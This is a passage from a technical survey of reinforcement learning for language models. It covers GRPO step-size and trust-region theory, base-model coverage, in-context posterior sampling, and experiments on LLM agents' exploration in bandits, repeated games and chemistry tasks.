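GRPO, a common method for tasks that software can check, estimates the average from a group of G answers to the same prompt. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, where R is the score:

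A(yᵢ) = R(yᵢ) − [ R(y₁) + … + R(y_G) ] / G

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores and by the length of the answer.

If one answer out of 16 is right and scores 1, its advantage before this division is 15/16, and each wrong answer gets −1/16. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the weights. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 tries, the probability that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. The model therefore needs 63 groups on average, about 1,000 answers, to get a group it can learn from. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but the model still needs about 1,000 answers per success.

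A very large group would remove the sampling noise but not the underlying problem. Let J be the success rate on a prompt. Right answers then have an advantage of 1 − J and wrong ones −J, so the exact gradient is

J(1 − J) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the averages of ∇ log π(y|x) over right and wrong answers. The factor J(1 − J) is 0.25 at J = 0.5 and only 0.001 at J = 0.001. Softmax policy gradients with a table are slow for the same reason when the best action has a low probability.

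### Step sizes

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study how large each step should be when the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They follow the log-odds of success, ln(J/(1 − J)). If a step has length η, and m measures how well its direction agrees with g⁺ − g⁻, the log-odds rise by at least

mη − (L + 8G²)η²

Here G bounds the size of ∇ log π(y|x), and L bounds how quickly it changes as the weights move. The gain grows with η and the possible loss with η², so large steps are risky. A step of at most m/(2(L + 8G²)) keeps at least half of the gain. If every step meets this limit, and none exceeds 1/(2√L), the success rate after K steps is at least

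J₀ / ( J₀ + (1 − J₀) e^(−M/2) )

where J₀ is the initial success rate and M is the sum of mη over all steps. Starting from a success rate of 0.001, the bound reaches 50% at M = 13.8 and 99% at M = 23. If J₀ = 0, it stays at zero forever.

They also construct a problem where every step points in the right direction but is too long, so each step lowers the success rate, which eventually approaches zero. This can happen when an update's effect varies more among wrong answers than among right ones. They consider that plausible for language models, because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

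The longest safe step also depends on the length of the answer. When they analyze training token by token, the limit is proportional to (1 − J) divided by the typical length. GRPO's division by length therefore has a theoretical justification. Its division by the standard deviation, however, makes steps too long when J is high, because they shrink like √(J(1 − J)) instead of 1 − J. The last column below shows the resulting ratio of GRPO's step to the limit, scaled to equal 1 at a success rate of 50%:

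| Success rate J | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers | GRPO's step relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.33 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 90% | 81% | 3 |
| 99% | 15% | 10 |

Suk and Duan suspect that this is why training often stalls below 100%. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of maths problems, and accuracy rose with an estimate of M much as the theory predicts. That supports the general picture, but a developer can't use it to find a safe step size, because L and G are worst-case bounds over all answers and can't be read from a training log. A step that is safe for one prompt may also be too long for another.

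### How far one update may move a model

Developers often use the same batch of answers for several updates, so the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. An improvement bound shows how far it can drift before the old answers stop being a reliable guide. The classical bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite without discounting. Qi and colleagues proved a version for texts of at most T tokens with an undiscounted score:

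new average score − old average score ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

Here ξ is the largest possible size of a score, and L′ is an estimate of the gain based on the old answers. D is the largest share of probability that the update moves between possible next tokens in any context.

L′ is at most 2ξTD, so the right-hand side can be positive only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For a 1,000-token answer, that requires the update to move at most about 0.1% of the probability in any context.

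Actual training is much less cautious. PPO and GRPO usually stop rewarding further change once a sampled token's probability has changed by a set percentage, often about 20%. As Qi and colleagues point out, this lets a token's probability fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a shift of 19 percentage points. For 1,000 tokens and scores up to 1, a shift of that size makes the penalty term about 72,000. Yet the same rule restricts a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a shift of less than one percentage point.

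Their second bound replaces the penalty with 4ξD̄, where D̄ is the expected total probability moved across all tokens of an answer. L′ is at most 2ξD̄, so the right-hand side is never positive. The bound can therefore limit the damage from an update but can never guarantee an improvement. Qi and colleagues use the theory mainly to motivate a new rule that directly limits the estimated movement of probability. The evidence for this rule is mostly from experiments, in which training with it was more stable and more efficient than with GRPO.

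### Coverage by the base model

A model with a success rate of 10⁻¹² on some task will practically never stumble on a good answer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether cleverer exploration could make up for a poor base model. Their measure of the base model is the coverage coefficient

C = max over x and y of π⋆(y|x) / π_base(y|x)

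where π⋆ is the best policy. If π⋆ always gives an answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 tries, C is at least 1,000. "Best" here means the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty, β times the divergence from the base model. The penalty keeps C below e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000.

Foster and colleagues count the answers that someone has to score separately from the answers that the model has to generate. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs only on the order of d²/ε² scores however poor the coverage is, where d is the number of adjustable weights and ε is the acceptable error. But nobody has shown that XPO can run in a reasonable time.

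For the second cost, they proved that coverage is unavoidable. Consider any algorithm that can use the model only by sampling from it. On some problems, it must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or generate a number of samples of order

min{ C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) }

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. The algorithm can search through exponentially many settings of the weights, or keep sampling from the base model until it finds the answer.

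They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs a number of samples proportional to C, but the number of scores it needs doesn't depend on C. It generates many answers but gets a score for one only when its features differ enough from those of the answers already scored. The resulting policy needs about C samples from the base model for each answer, so with C = 1,000, a refund agent would write about 1,000 drafts per reply. They also prove that methods which explore only with ordinary policies from their model class cannot both use few scores and run in a reasonable time.

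Exploring token by token can take much less computation. If the best policy doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens, the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, but the probability of each token rises only by a factor of 2. Foster and colleagues proved that, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, the computation required can depend on the factor per token.

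All these results apply to policies in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if every layer of the network except the last were frozen. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning of large models behaves roughly like this, but they present their setting as a starting point for the general case. Coverage can be partly measured. On the business tasks that Qwen3.8-27B had solved at least once before RL fine-tuning, there were successes to reinforce. On the rest, 20 tries can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 1 in 1,000, because even at the higher rate there is only about a 2% chance of any success in 20 tries.

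### After training

These theorems concern the average score on prompts drawn from the training distribution. They don't cover a trained model's performance on a different mix of requests.

Suppose one request in 1,000 in the training simulator involves a gift card, and the agent handles all of these wrongly and everything else correctly. Its success rate in the simulator is 99.9%, but at a shop where a tenth of requests involve gift cards, it is 90%. A perfect optimization theorem for the simulator would not have revealed this drop. The agent will keep making the same mistake unless something in its prompt changes its behavior.

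### Posterior sampling by prediction

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, specifically to adapt through its prompt. They call it a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

The model is trained on data from many tasks. Each example contains a record of past actions and rewards in one task, a current state, and the best action in that state, which the model learns to predict from the other two. In a new task, the model starts with an empty record, samples an action from its prediction, adds the result to the record, and repeats, while its weights stay fixed.

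This model explores even though nobody trains it to. An example with two equally common tasks, each with two arms, shows why. In task 1, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. In task 2, these probabilities are swapped. After a single pull of arm 1 that gives a reward of 1, the probability of task 1 is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. So 60% of the training examples with this record have "arm 1" as their label. A model that predicts labels as well as possible therefore gives arm 1 a probability of 0.6, as Thompson sampling does.

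Lee and colleagues proved that this holds in general: under their assumptions, a DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling. It therefore inherits PSRL's regret bound for MDPs, multiplied by a factor c, the largest ratio between how common a task is in deployment and how common it was in training. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- For every possible record, the model's predictions equal the true probabilities in the training distribution. 
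- The labels show the optimal action for each training task.
- Every task that occurs in deployment also occurred in training, so that c is finite.
- The actions in the training records depend only on what the agent had seen, never on hidden knowledge of the task.
- In MDPs, the model also sees its earlier states and actions from the current episode, so that it acts consistently on one guess about the task. The basic version of DPT lacks this input and is only an approximation.

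In experiments, a DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling on bandits with five arms. Lee and colleagues also tested it in a dark room of 10 × 10 squares with a hidden goal. Given records of random movement with an average return of 1.1, it achieved an average return of 61.5 on goals it hadn't seen in training.

### Training on finite data

No real model fits its training distribution perfectly. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, bound the effect of this error. Let n be the number of training records, T the number of rounds, and N a measure of how many different models the network can represent. If the rewards are at most 1 in size, the trained model's expected total reward differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most about

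T² · √ρ · ( √( log(NT/δ)/n ) + √ε )

up to a constant. Here ε measures how well the best available network can imitate Thompson sampling. The ratio ρ measures how much the training records differ from those that Thompson sampling would produce. 

This bound is very loose at the scale of typical experiments. With 500 rounds and 80,000 training records, T²/√n is about 880, even if we set ρ and the logarithm to 1 and ε to 0. An agent whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most 500 over those rounds.

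The ratio ρ can make the bound far worse. If the imitated algorithm always picked one particular arm, and the records came from uniformly random choices among five arms, each round would multiply ρ by 5. After 500 rounds, ρ would be about 10³⁴⁹. Thompson sampling doesn't always pick the same arm, but it eventually settles on one. Random records don't weaken the theorem by Lee and colleagues, which assumes a perfect fit, but they can make this bound useless. Lin and colleagues note that better records may lower ρ.

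They also show that transformers can represent good algorithms. For example, a transformer with 2H + 8 layers can carry out a slightly randomized version of UCBVI, so 12 sufficiently wide layers would be enough for the two-step refund desk. This shows that suitable weights exist, but the regret bounds also assume that training finds the best-fitting weights, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

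### Two tests for posterior sampling

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained models do posterior sampling. They derived two properties that every posterior sampler must have and used only the models' predictions to check for them.

Under the first property, sufficient-statistic invariance, a model's action probabilities should stay the same when the record changes but the statistics relevant to the decision do not. In the example with two arms, a win followed by a loss on arm 1 leaves the probability of task 1 at 0.5, and so does a loss followed by a win. More generally, in a simple bandit only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm matter. Chen and colleagues changed records while keeping these figures the same, either by sorting the entries by reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with their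 average plus noise that cancels out.

The other property, the martingale property, requires that an agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will move. The agent that assigns task 1 a probability of 0.6 expects the next pull of arm 1 to give a reward with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it does, the probability of task 1 rises to 0.69, and otherwise it falls to 0.5. The average is 0.52 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. Testing for this property requires a model that predicts future rewards as well as actions. A DPT can't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that can, DPT′ and GDPT.

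The experiments used small four-layer transformers trained on three kinds of bandits: those with normally distributed rewards, rewards of 0 or 1, and rewards that are linear in known features. All three models failed every invariance test, each of which used 5,000 tasks. DPT′ also failed all its martingale tests, and GDPT failed all but two.

Sensitivity to order was not the main cause of these failures. Chen and colleagues redesigned DPT and DPT′ so that order could not matter. The redesigned models passed the sorting test by construction, but they still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

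Yet the models often chose well. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret stayed close to Thompson sampling's. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a model does posterior sampling.

The p-values are tiny, many below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but they don't measure how large the deviations are. If a change to the record shifted an arm's probability by only 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 5,000 pairs would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹². So the tests rule out exact posterior sampling, but not a close approximation.

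Suppose a model's action probabilities differ from those of Thompson sampling by at most ε in each round, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal. By round t, the two have made different choices with probability at most εt, and after that the model may lose up to 1 more per round than Thompson sampling. The extra regret over T rounds is therefore at most about εT²/2. With T = 500, this bound is 12.5 for ε = 0.0001 but 1,250 for ε = 0.01, which exceeds the 500 that an agent can lose in total. A deviation of one percentage point per round therefore makes the guarantee inherited from Thompson sampling uninformative, even if the model performs well in practice.

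DPTs are small networks built for one purpose. For general language models, Chen and colleagues cite Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), who applied martingale tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on synthetic tasks and found systematic violations. Those models are old, so the result doesn't settle how current ones behave, but it means that a theorem about an off-the-shelf model can't simply assume Bayesian behavior.

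### A planner that imitates experts

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Actions*, make such an assumption about agents in which a language model sets subgoals and other software carries them out. The model doesn't know which of a finite set of possible worlds it is in. Its training data contain histories from these worlds, with the subgoals an expert would have chosen. If the model has learned the distribution of these data perfectly, it imitates a mixture of the experts for the possible worlds, weighting each expert by the probability of its world given the history.

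Imitating experts can fail badly, because experts who know their world have no reason to investigate it. Suppose each shop has one of 1,000 approval codes for refunds, and the code is in a manual that the agent can open. Experts know their own shop's code and never open the manual. An agent that imitates them guesses a code on each request, and every wrong guess rules out only one code. It needs about 500 guesses on average, although opening the manual once would be enough.

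He and colleagues prove that there is a case in which a planner that always follows the model's suggestions has a regret of at least

0.5 T · (1 − 1/Z)^T

after T episodes, where Z is the number of possible worlds. With Z = T = 1,000, this is about 184. They describe this as linear regret, and it is linear if Z grows along with T. But for a fixed Z, the bound eventually vanishes: with Z = 1,000 and T = 10,000, it is only 0.2. The theorem therefore shows that imitation can fail for about as many episodes as there are possible worlds, not that it fails forever.

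Exploration solves the problem. In a randomly chosen fraction of episodes, the planner ignores the model and follows a separate exploration policy. This policy must produce noticeably different histories in any two worlds, with a squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how different two distributions are) of at least κ. The regret is then of order

H^(3/2) · √( (T/κ) · log(bZ√T) )

up to logarithmic factors, where b is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of two worlds. Unlike the bound for DPTs, which is an average over tasks, this one holds in every possible world. With H = 2, T = 10,000, κ = 0.1, Z = 1,000 and b = 1, the prescribed share of exploration is about 15%, or 1,500 episodes. In the example with approval codes, exploring means reading a manual, which is harmless. If it meant paying doubtful claims to see what happens, a shop might not accept it.

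The assumptions are strong, and the paper contains no experiments that test them. The true world must be on the list, and a developer must know an exploration policy that tells all the worlds apart. He and colleagues suggest that expert knowledge could come from sites such as Wikipedia, but such sites seldom record the best next step for a particular history in a particular shop. Another theorem drops the assumption of perfect training by adding an error term. Applying it to a commercial model would require a bound on that error, and the results of Falck and colleagues suggest that the error may not be small.

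### Agents in repeated games

When several agents learn at once, none of them faces a fixed MDP. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that play the same game with each other forever, such as shops that set prices every day. Its theorem concerns Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

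Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule and eventually plays nearly as well as possible given those beliefs, at least in the situations that arise. If all players are reasonably reasoning and some further conditions hold, their play eventually comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

Language models choose with some randomness, so Kang doesn't assume that they always pick the best response. Instead, an agent can draw one hypothesis about the other players from its beliefs and respond optimally to it. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the hypotheses and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this costs at most

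1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with the best response to all the hypotheses together. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is at most 0.02. The loss disappears as the agent becomes certain.

The theorem assumes that the agent's finite list of hypotheses includes the other players' true strategies, and that experience eventually rules out every alternative that would require a different response. It also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

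Kang tested the theory with the model Qwen3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and reports that the results confirmed its predictions. But in the version with both abilities, the model only chose the opponent's strategy from a short list, and the surrounding procedure then simulated a set of possible responses and selected the best one. The lists were designed so that a wrong hypothesis would soon conflict with the observed moves. The experiment shows that one can build an agent that meets the theory's assumptions, but not that an off-the-shelf model meets them by itself.

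The evidence for Bayesian updating is also disputed. Kang cites several papers in support of it, including one by Falck and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues say that paper found systematic violations of Bayesian updating.

Like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, Kang's result gives no limit on how long play can take to settle down. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for the players to betray each other. And if two shops' pricing agents keep prices high because each expects the other to punish a discount, neither gains by lowering its price, but their customers pay more.

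## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

The theorems in the previous section rest on assumptions that nobody has confirmed for a commercial language model. Experiments on simple decision problems can measure an agent's regret without those assumptions. In a bandit, the experimenter sets the payout rate of every arm and knows the best possible result, so the agent's regret can be calculated from its choices alone, even if the agent is a black box. In a repeated game, the experimenter can calculate afterwards what each fixed action would have earned against the opponents' moves. Regret can't be calculated this way at a real refund desk, because nobody knows the return of the best policy.

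### Suffix failure

In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave the five-armed bandit from the section on regret to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. One arm pays with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. In each round, the prompt described the problem and the history so far, and the model chose an arm. Five two-way choices produced 32 prompt designs:

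- The arms are buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The prompt hints at the need to explore, or it doesn't.
- The history is a raw list, or a summary with the number of pulls and the average reward of each arm.
- The model names one arm or gives a probability for each.
- The model reasons in writing first, or only answers.

Most runs lasted 100 rounds. Only GPT-4 with buttons, the hint, the summary and written reasoning explored well. It failed when a raw list replaced the summary.

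Most of the other configurations had suffix failures, in which the agent never chooses the best arm again after some point. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had them in more than 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. A few configurations failed instead because they kept choosing all the arms about equally often.

The greedy rule, which tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average, shows why suffix failures cause so much regret. With probability 0.4, the best arm gives no reward on its only trial. With probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87, at least one other arm gives a reward on its first trial, and its average then stays above zero. The greedy rule therefore never picks the best arm again in at least 0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 35% of runs. Each of these runs adds 0.2 to the expected regret every round, so the overall expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

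Total reward can hide this problem in a short run. An agent that always pulls the best arm earns 60 in 100 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 from luck alone, so ten runs can't separate methods that differ by a few points. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than the successful configuration, even though half of its runs ended in suffix failure.

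*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports the same failure in a newer small model, Llama 3.1 8B. At temperatures up to 1, between 85% and 90% of runs had suffix failures. The average regret after 500 rounds was 87 to 90 out of a possible 100, compared with 18 for a UCB rule and 26 for Thompson sampling. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random, but this is a poor way to explore because two differently worded answers can name the same arm. A temperature of 1.5 removed the suffix failures and lowered the regret to 35, but the model still didn't exploit the best arm consistently, and it produced more invalid answers. Sampling from a list of complete candidate actions, more randomly at first than later, reduced the regret to 29.

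### Exploring and exploiting separately

An agent may abandon the best arm because it doesn't explore, or because it can't tell from its history which arm has done best. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately, and they later extended the tests to newer models.

In the simplest test of exploitation, the prompt lists past rewards for five arms, and the model has to pick the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially with long lists, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. So part of GPT-4's trouble in 2024 was probably poor arithmetic, which would also explain why a summary helped so much.

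In a harder test, the best arm depends on numbers that change from round to round. With two arms and two numbers, GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression did better than both. GPT-4 with a Python interpreter did better than GPT-5.2, but the experiment took more than six hours and cost about $70, compared with a few minutes and a few dollars without the interpreter.

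Linear regression had an advantage in that test because the rewards were linear. But it also outperformed the models when the situations were described in words and the rewards were not linear, even though it found the best action only about 70% of the time. The models did much better at proposing promising candidates from a very large set of options, which a later section covers.

### Stating the right action and taking it

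In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found three causes of poor exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters.

One problem was that the models were greedy and soon settled on the best of the few arms they had tried. In 50 rounds with ten arms, the smallest model tried four arms on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 2.5.

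Another failure was frequency bias, a tendency to repeat the most common action in the prompt. When one arm appeared many times in the history, the smallest model chose it 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

The third was a "knowing-doing gap". Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of each arm and act on the result. The model calculated the right arm in 87% of cases, but it took that arm in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it took the best of the arms it had already tried instead of trying a new one. When it had to try every arm once at the start, the largest model came close to UCB's performance.

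RL fine-tuning helped somewhat. The share of arms that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and it rose further with an extra reward for choosing untried arms.

But training can lower regret without teaching a model to explore reliably. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandits in two ways. Supervised training used worked examples of UCB calculations, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model whenever it chose the same arm as UCB. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, each run for 300 rounds:

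| Agent | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Runs that never chose the best arm from round 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Model trained on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

By average reward, the trained models match UCB, yet they abandon the best arm more often. The difference from UCB is only six runs compared with three, which could easily be chance. The formula that the model rewarded for matching UCB wrote in 98% of its explanations is stronger evidence. It scores an arm as

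average reward + C · √( ln(Nₐ + 1) / Nₐ )

where Nₐ is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The real UCB rule has ln t in place of ln(Nₐ + 1), with t the current round, so the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing. With C = 0.5, an arm with two pulls has a UCB bonus of 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300. In the model's version the bonus stays at 0.37, so the agent may never return to that arm.

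The training reward helps explain this. UCB picked the arm with the highest average in 95% of rounds, so a model can earn most of the reward for matching UCB by always picking that arm.

### Losses that change

The payout rates of these bandits never change. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, studied a setting in which they can change arbitrarily, even in response to the agent. In each round t, the agent gives a probability πₜ(a) for each action a. It then sees the losses ℓₜ(a) of all actions, including those it didn't take. Its regret is

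Regret(T) = Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a) ℓₜ(a) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

Regret compares an agent's total loss with that of the best single action in hindsight, so an agent that switches actions at the right moments can have negative regret. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, for every sequence of losses.

The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models. The prompts contained the history but didn't ask the models to minimize regret. As no standard method existed for checking sublinear growth in a finite run, Park and colleagues devised two tests:

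- The trend test counts how often the regret per round, Regret(t)/t, falls from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, 18 or more falls in 24 comparisons would have a probability of only 1.1%.
- The regression test fits a curve of the form c · t^β to the regret. An exponent β below 1 suggests sublinear growth.

Most models passed both tests when the losses were random or followed a straight line or a sine wave. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. The results were similar in repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 random games with three or four players. If every player in a game has sublinear regret, their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance.

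Neither test can prove that growth is sublinear. Suppose the regret after t rounds is 5 + 0.1t, which is linear. The regret per round, 0.1 + 5/t, falls every round, so the trend test gives the smallest possible p-value. Over 500 rounds, the regression gives an exponent of about 0.6. In Park and colleagues' runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4o had exponents of 0.83 to 0.86 on three of the four loss types, while a standard algorithm had 0.60 to 0.76. An exponent of 0.85 means the regret grows by 80% when the number of rounds doubles.

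They also looked for sequences on which GPT-4 fails. A classic trap alternates the losses of two actions between 0 and 10. It defeats follow-the-leader, which always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far, because that action is always about to incur the high loss. GPT-4 detected the pattern and avoided the trap. But GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both failed on two variations, in that neither test could rule out linear regret.

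In one variation, the alternating losses contain noise. In the other, an adversary sees the agent's probabilities and assigns a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. An agent that always gives one action a probability of 0.6 loses an average of 6 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5. The agent's regret after T rounds is therefore at least T. To keep regret sublinear, an agent has to move its probabilities towards 50–50.

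### Follow-the-perturbed-leader and the regret-loss

Park and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the successes. They assume that the training text describes many decision problems, each with fixed but hidden true losses z. For each problem, the text contains noisy observations of z, followed by the best action for z. A model that predicts such text perfectly chooses actions by posterior sampling, like the decision-pretrained transformers in the previous section.

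In the simplest case, z and the noise are both normally distributed with variance 1. If the observed losses of an action add up to L after t rounds, its true loss has a posterior mean of L/(t + 1) and a variance of 1/(t + 1). Drawing a value for each action from this distribution and picking the smallest is equivalent to picking the smallest value of

L + √(t + 1) · ε

where ε is standard normal noise. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader, a known no-regret algorithm that adds random noise to each total before choosing. The noise stops an adversary from predicting the choice. Under these assumptions, training on problems with fixed losses therefore produces an agent that also copes with changing ones.

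Nobody outside the companies can check whether real training data look like this, and Park and colleagues call the explanation hypothetical. When they fitted the noise level to GPT-4's choices, the formula predicted its behavior well on problems where its regret was low, but not on those where it failed.

They also propose training a network to minimize regret directly, which requires no examples of correct actions. Their ideal objective, the regret-loss, is the network's largest regret on any sequence of losses. Finding the sequence that produces the largest regret is hard, so in practice they draw N random sequences and give those with high regret more weight, for example in proportion to the k-th power of the regret. With k = 5, a sequence with twice the regret of another gets 32 times the weight.

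If training finds the minimum and uses enough data, the worst-case regret comes close to the lowest that the network's design allows. Park and colleagues proved a stronger result for a very simple network, a single layer of linear attention. Under some conditions on the losses and the available decisions, its best weights carry out follow-the-regularized-leader, a no-regret algorithm that minimizes past losses plus a penalty on extreme choices. Small transformers trained with the regret-loss had low regret on both variations where GPT-4 had failed, although GPT-4 remained better in repeated games. These results show that networks can be trained for low regret, but the experiments didn't include a large language model.

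### Choosing experiments in chemistry and biology

In experiments with buttons or abstract losses, a language model has little chance to use what it has learned from text. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on problems where this knowledge might help. The seven datasets cover two chemical reactions, two proteins, short peptides, metal catalysts and materials for solar cells. Each lists between 301 and about 159,000 candidates with their measured results, so looking up a result replaces a laboratory experiment. In each of ten cycles, the agent chooses a batch of three to ten candidates and sees their results.

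The baselines use Bayesian optimization. A statistical model predicts the result of every untested candidate and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule such as UCB or Thompson sampling then uses both to pick the next batch. Akke and colleagues scaled the scores so that random choice gets 0 and the best statistical method on each dataset gets 1.

They varied how much the prompt revealed. The full version named the reaction and every ingredient. A second version replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical properties. The "blind" version disguised the problem completely, with options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

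No configuration decisively beat the average of the statistical methods across the datasets. In one comparison of all five models with reasoning on, the 95% interval for the average score was 0.66 to 0.82 with the full prompt and 0.63 to 0.77 with the blind one. Akke and colleagues estimate that prior knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. With the full prompt, the models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell materials and the peptides but fell short of it on the other datasets. Seven datasets are too few for the average to show a small advantage for either side.

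Prior knowledge sometimes led to worse choices. In one reaction, the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) is the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 picked it in 48.5% of its selections with the blind prompt but only 5.6% with the full one. With the full prompt, it picked the well-known ligand X-Phos 63.3% of the time. A Google Scholar search for X-Phos with palladium finds 2,600 results, compared with 13 for CgMe-PPh.

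Knowledge can also make a test too easy. On an eighth dataset, of 192 perovskites, every model proposed one of the top three candidates in its first batch, before seeing any results. This stopped when Akke and colleagues removed the names. They took this change as a sign of memorization and dropped the dataset from the benchmark.

### Overreaction to new data

Akke and colleagues wanted to know whether a model relies too much on prior knowledge or on new results, which the scores don't show. They had GPT-5-mini read the models' written reasoning and estimate the probability each model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best candidate. They also estimated these probabilities from the models' choices, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76. They left out the metal catalysts, for which the probabilities were too hard to measure.

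One of their tests uses the martingale property from the previous section: a rational agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will move. If high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the agent has been overreacting. Another test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational agent, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. If an agent's belief in one of two options goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5, the movement is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, but the agent is as uncertain as before.

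Measurement errors can make a rational agent fail both tests. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it wouldn't remove a lasting bias in GPT-5-mini's reading.

After the correction, all five models still overreacted on every dataset and prompt version tested. Their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. What the models had learned in training therefore did not keep them from changing their beliefs, though it could still affect their choices, as with X-Phos.

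### Intending to explore

In 92% of the reasoning traces, the model wrote about exploring. Of the ideas for exploration that named specific options, 94% named at least one that the model then selected. But the model explored very little in its choices. Stronger statements about exploring were not associated with choices that were rarer or further from earlier ones.

To measure this, Akke and colleagues fitted a formula to each agent's choices, in which the probability of choosing candidate x is proportional to

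exp( V·μ(x) + U·σ(x) )

Here μ(x) is the predicted result and σ(x) the uncertainty, both on a standardized scale. A positive U means the agent favors uncertain candidates. For the reasoning models, U was about −3, so a candidate whose uncertainty was one standard deviation higher was about 20 times less likely to be chosen, other things being equal. Every statistical method that used predictions had a higher U. The models stayed close to candidates already in the prompt, which Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. Only a method that changes one component of the best candidate so far stayed closer.

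They then changed the set-up in three ways:

- They added a sentence telling the model to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty. This hardly changed how much it explored, though they tried only one wording.
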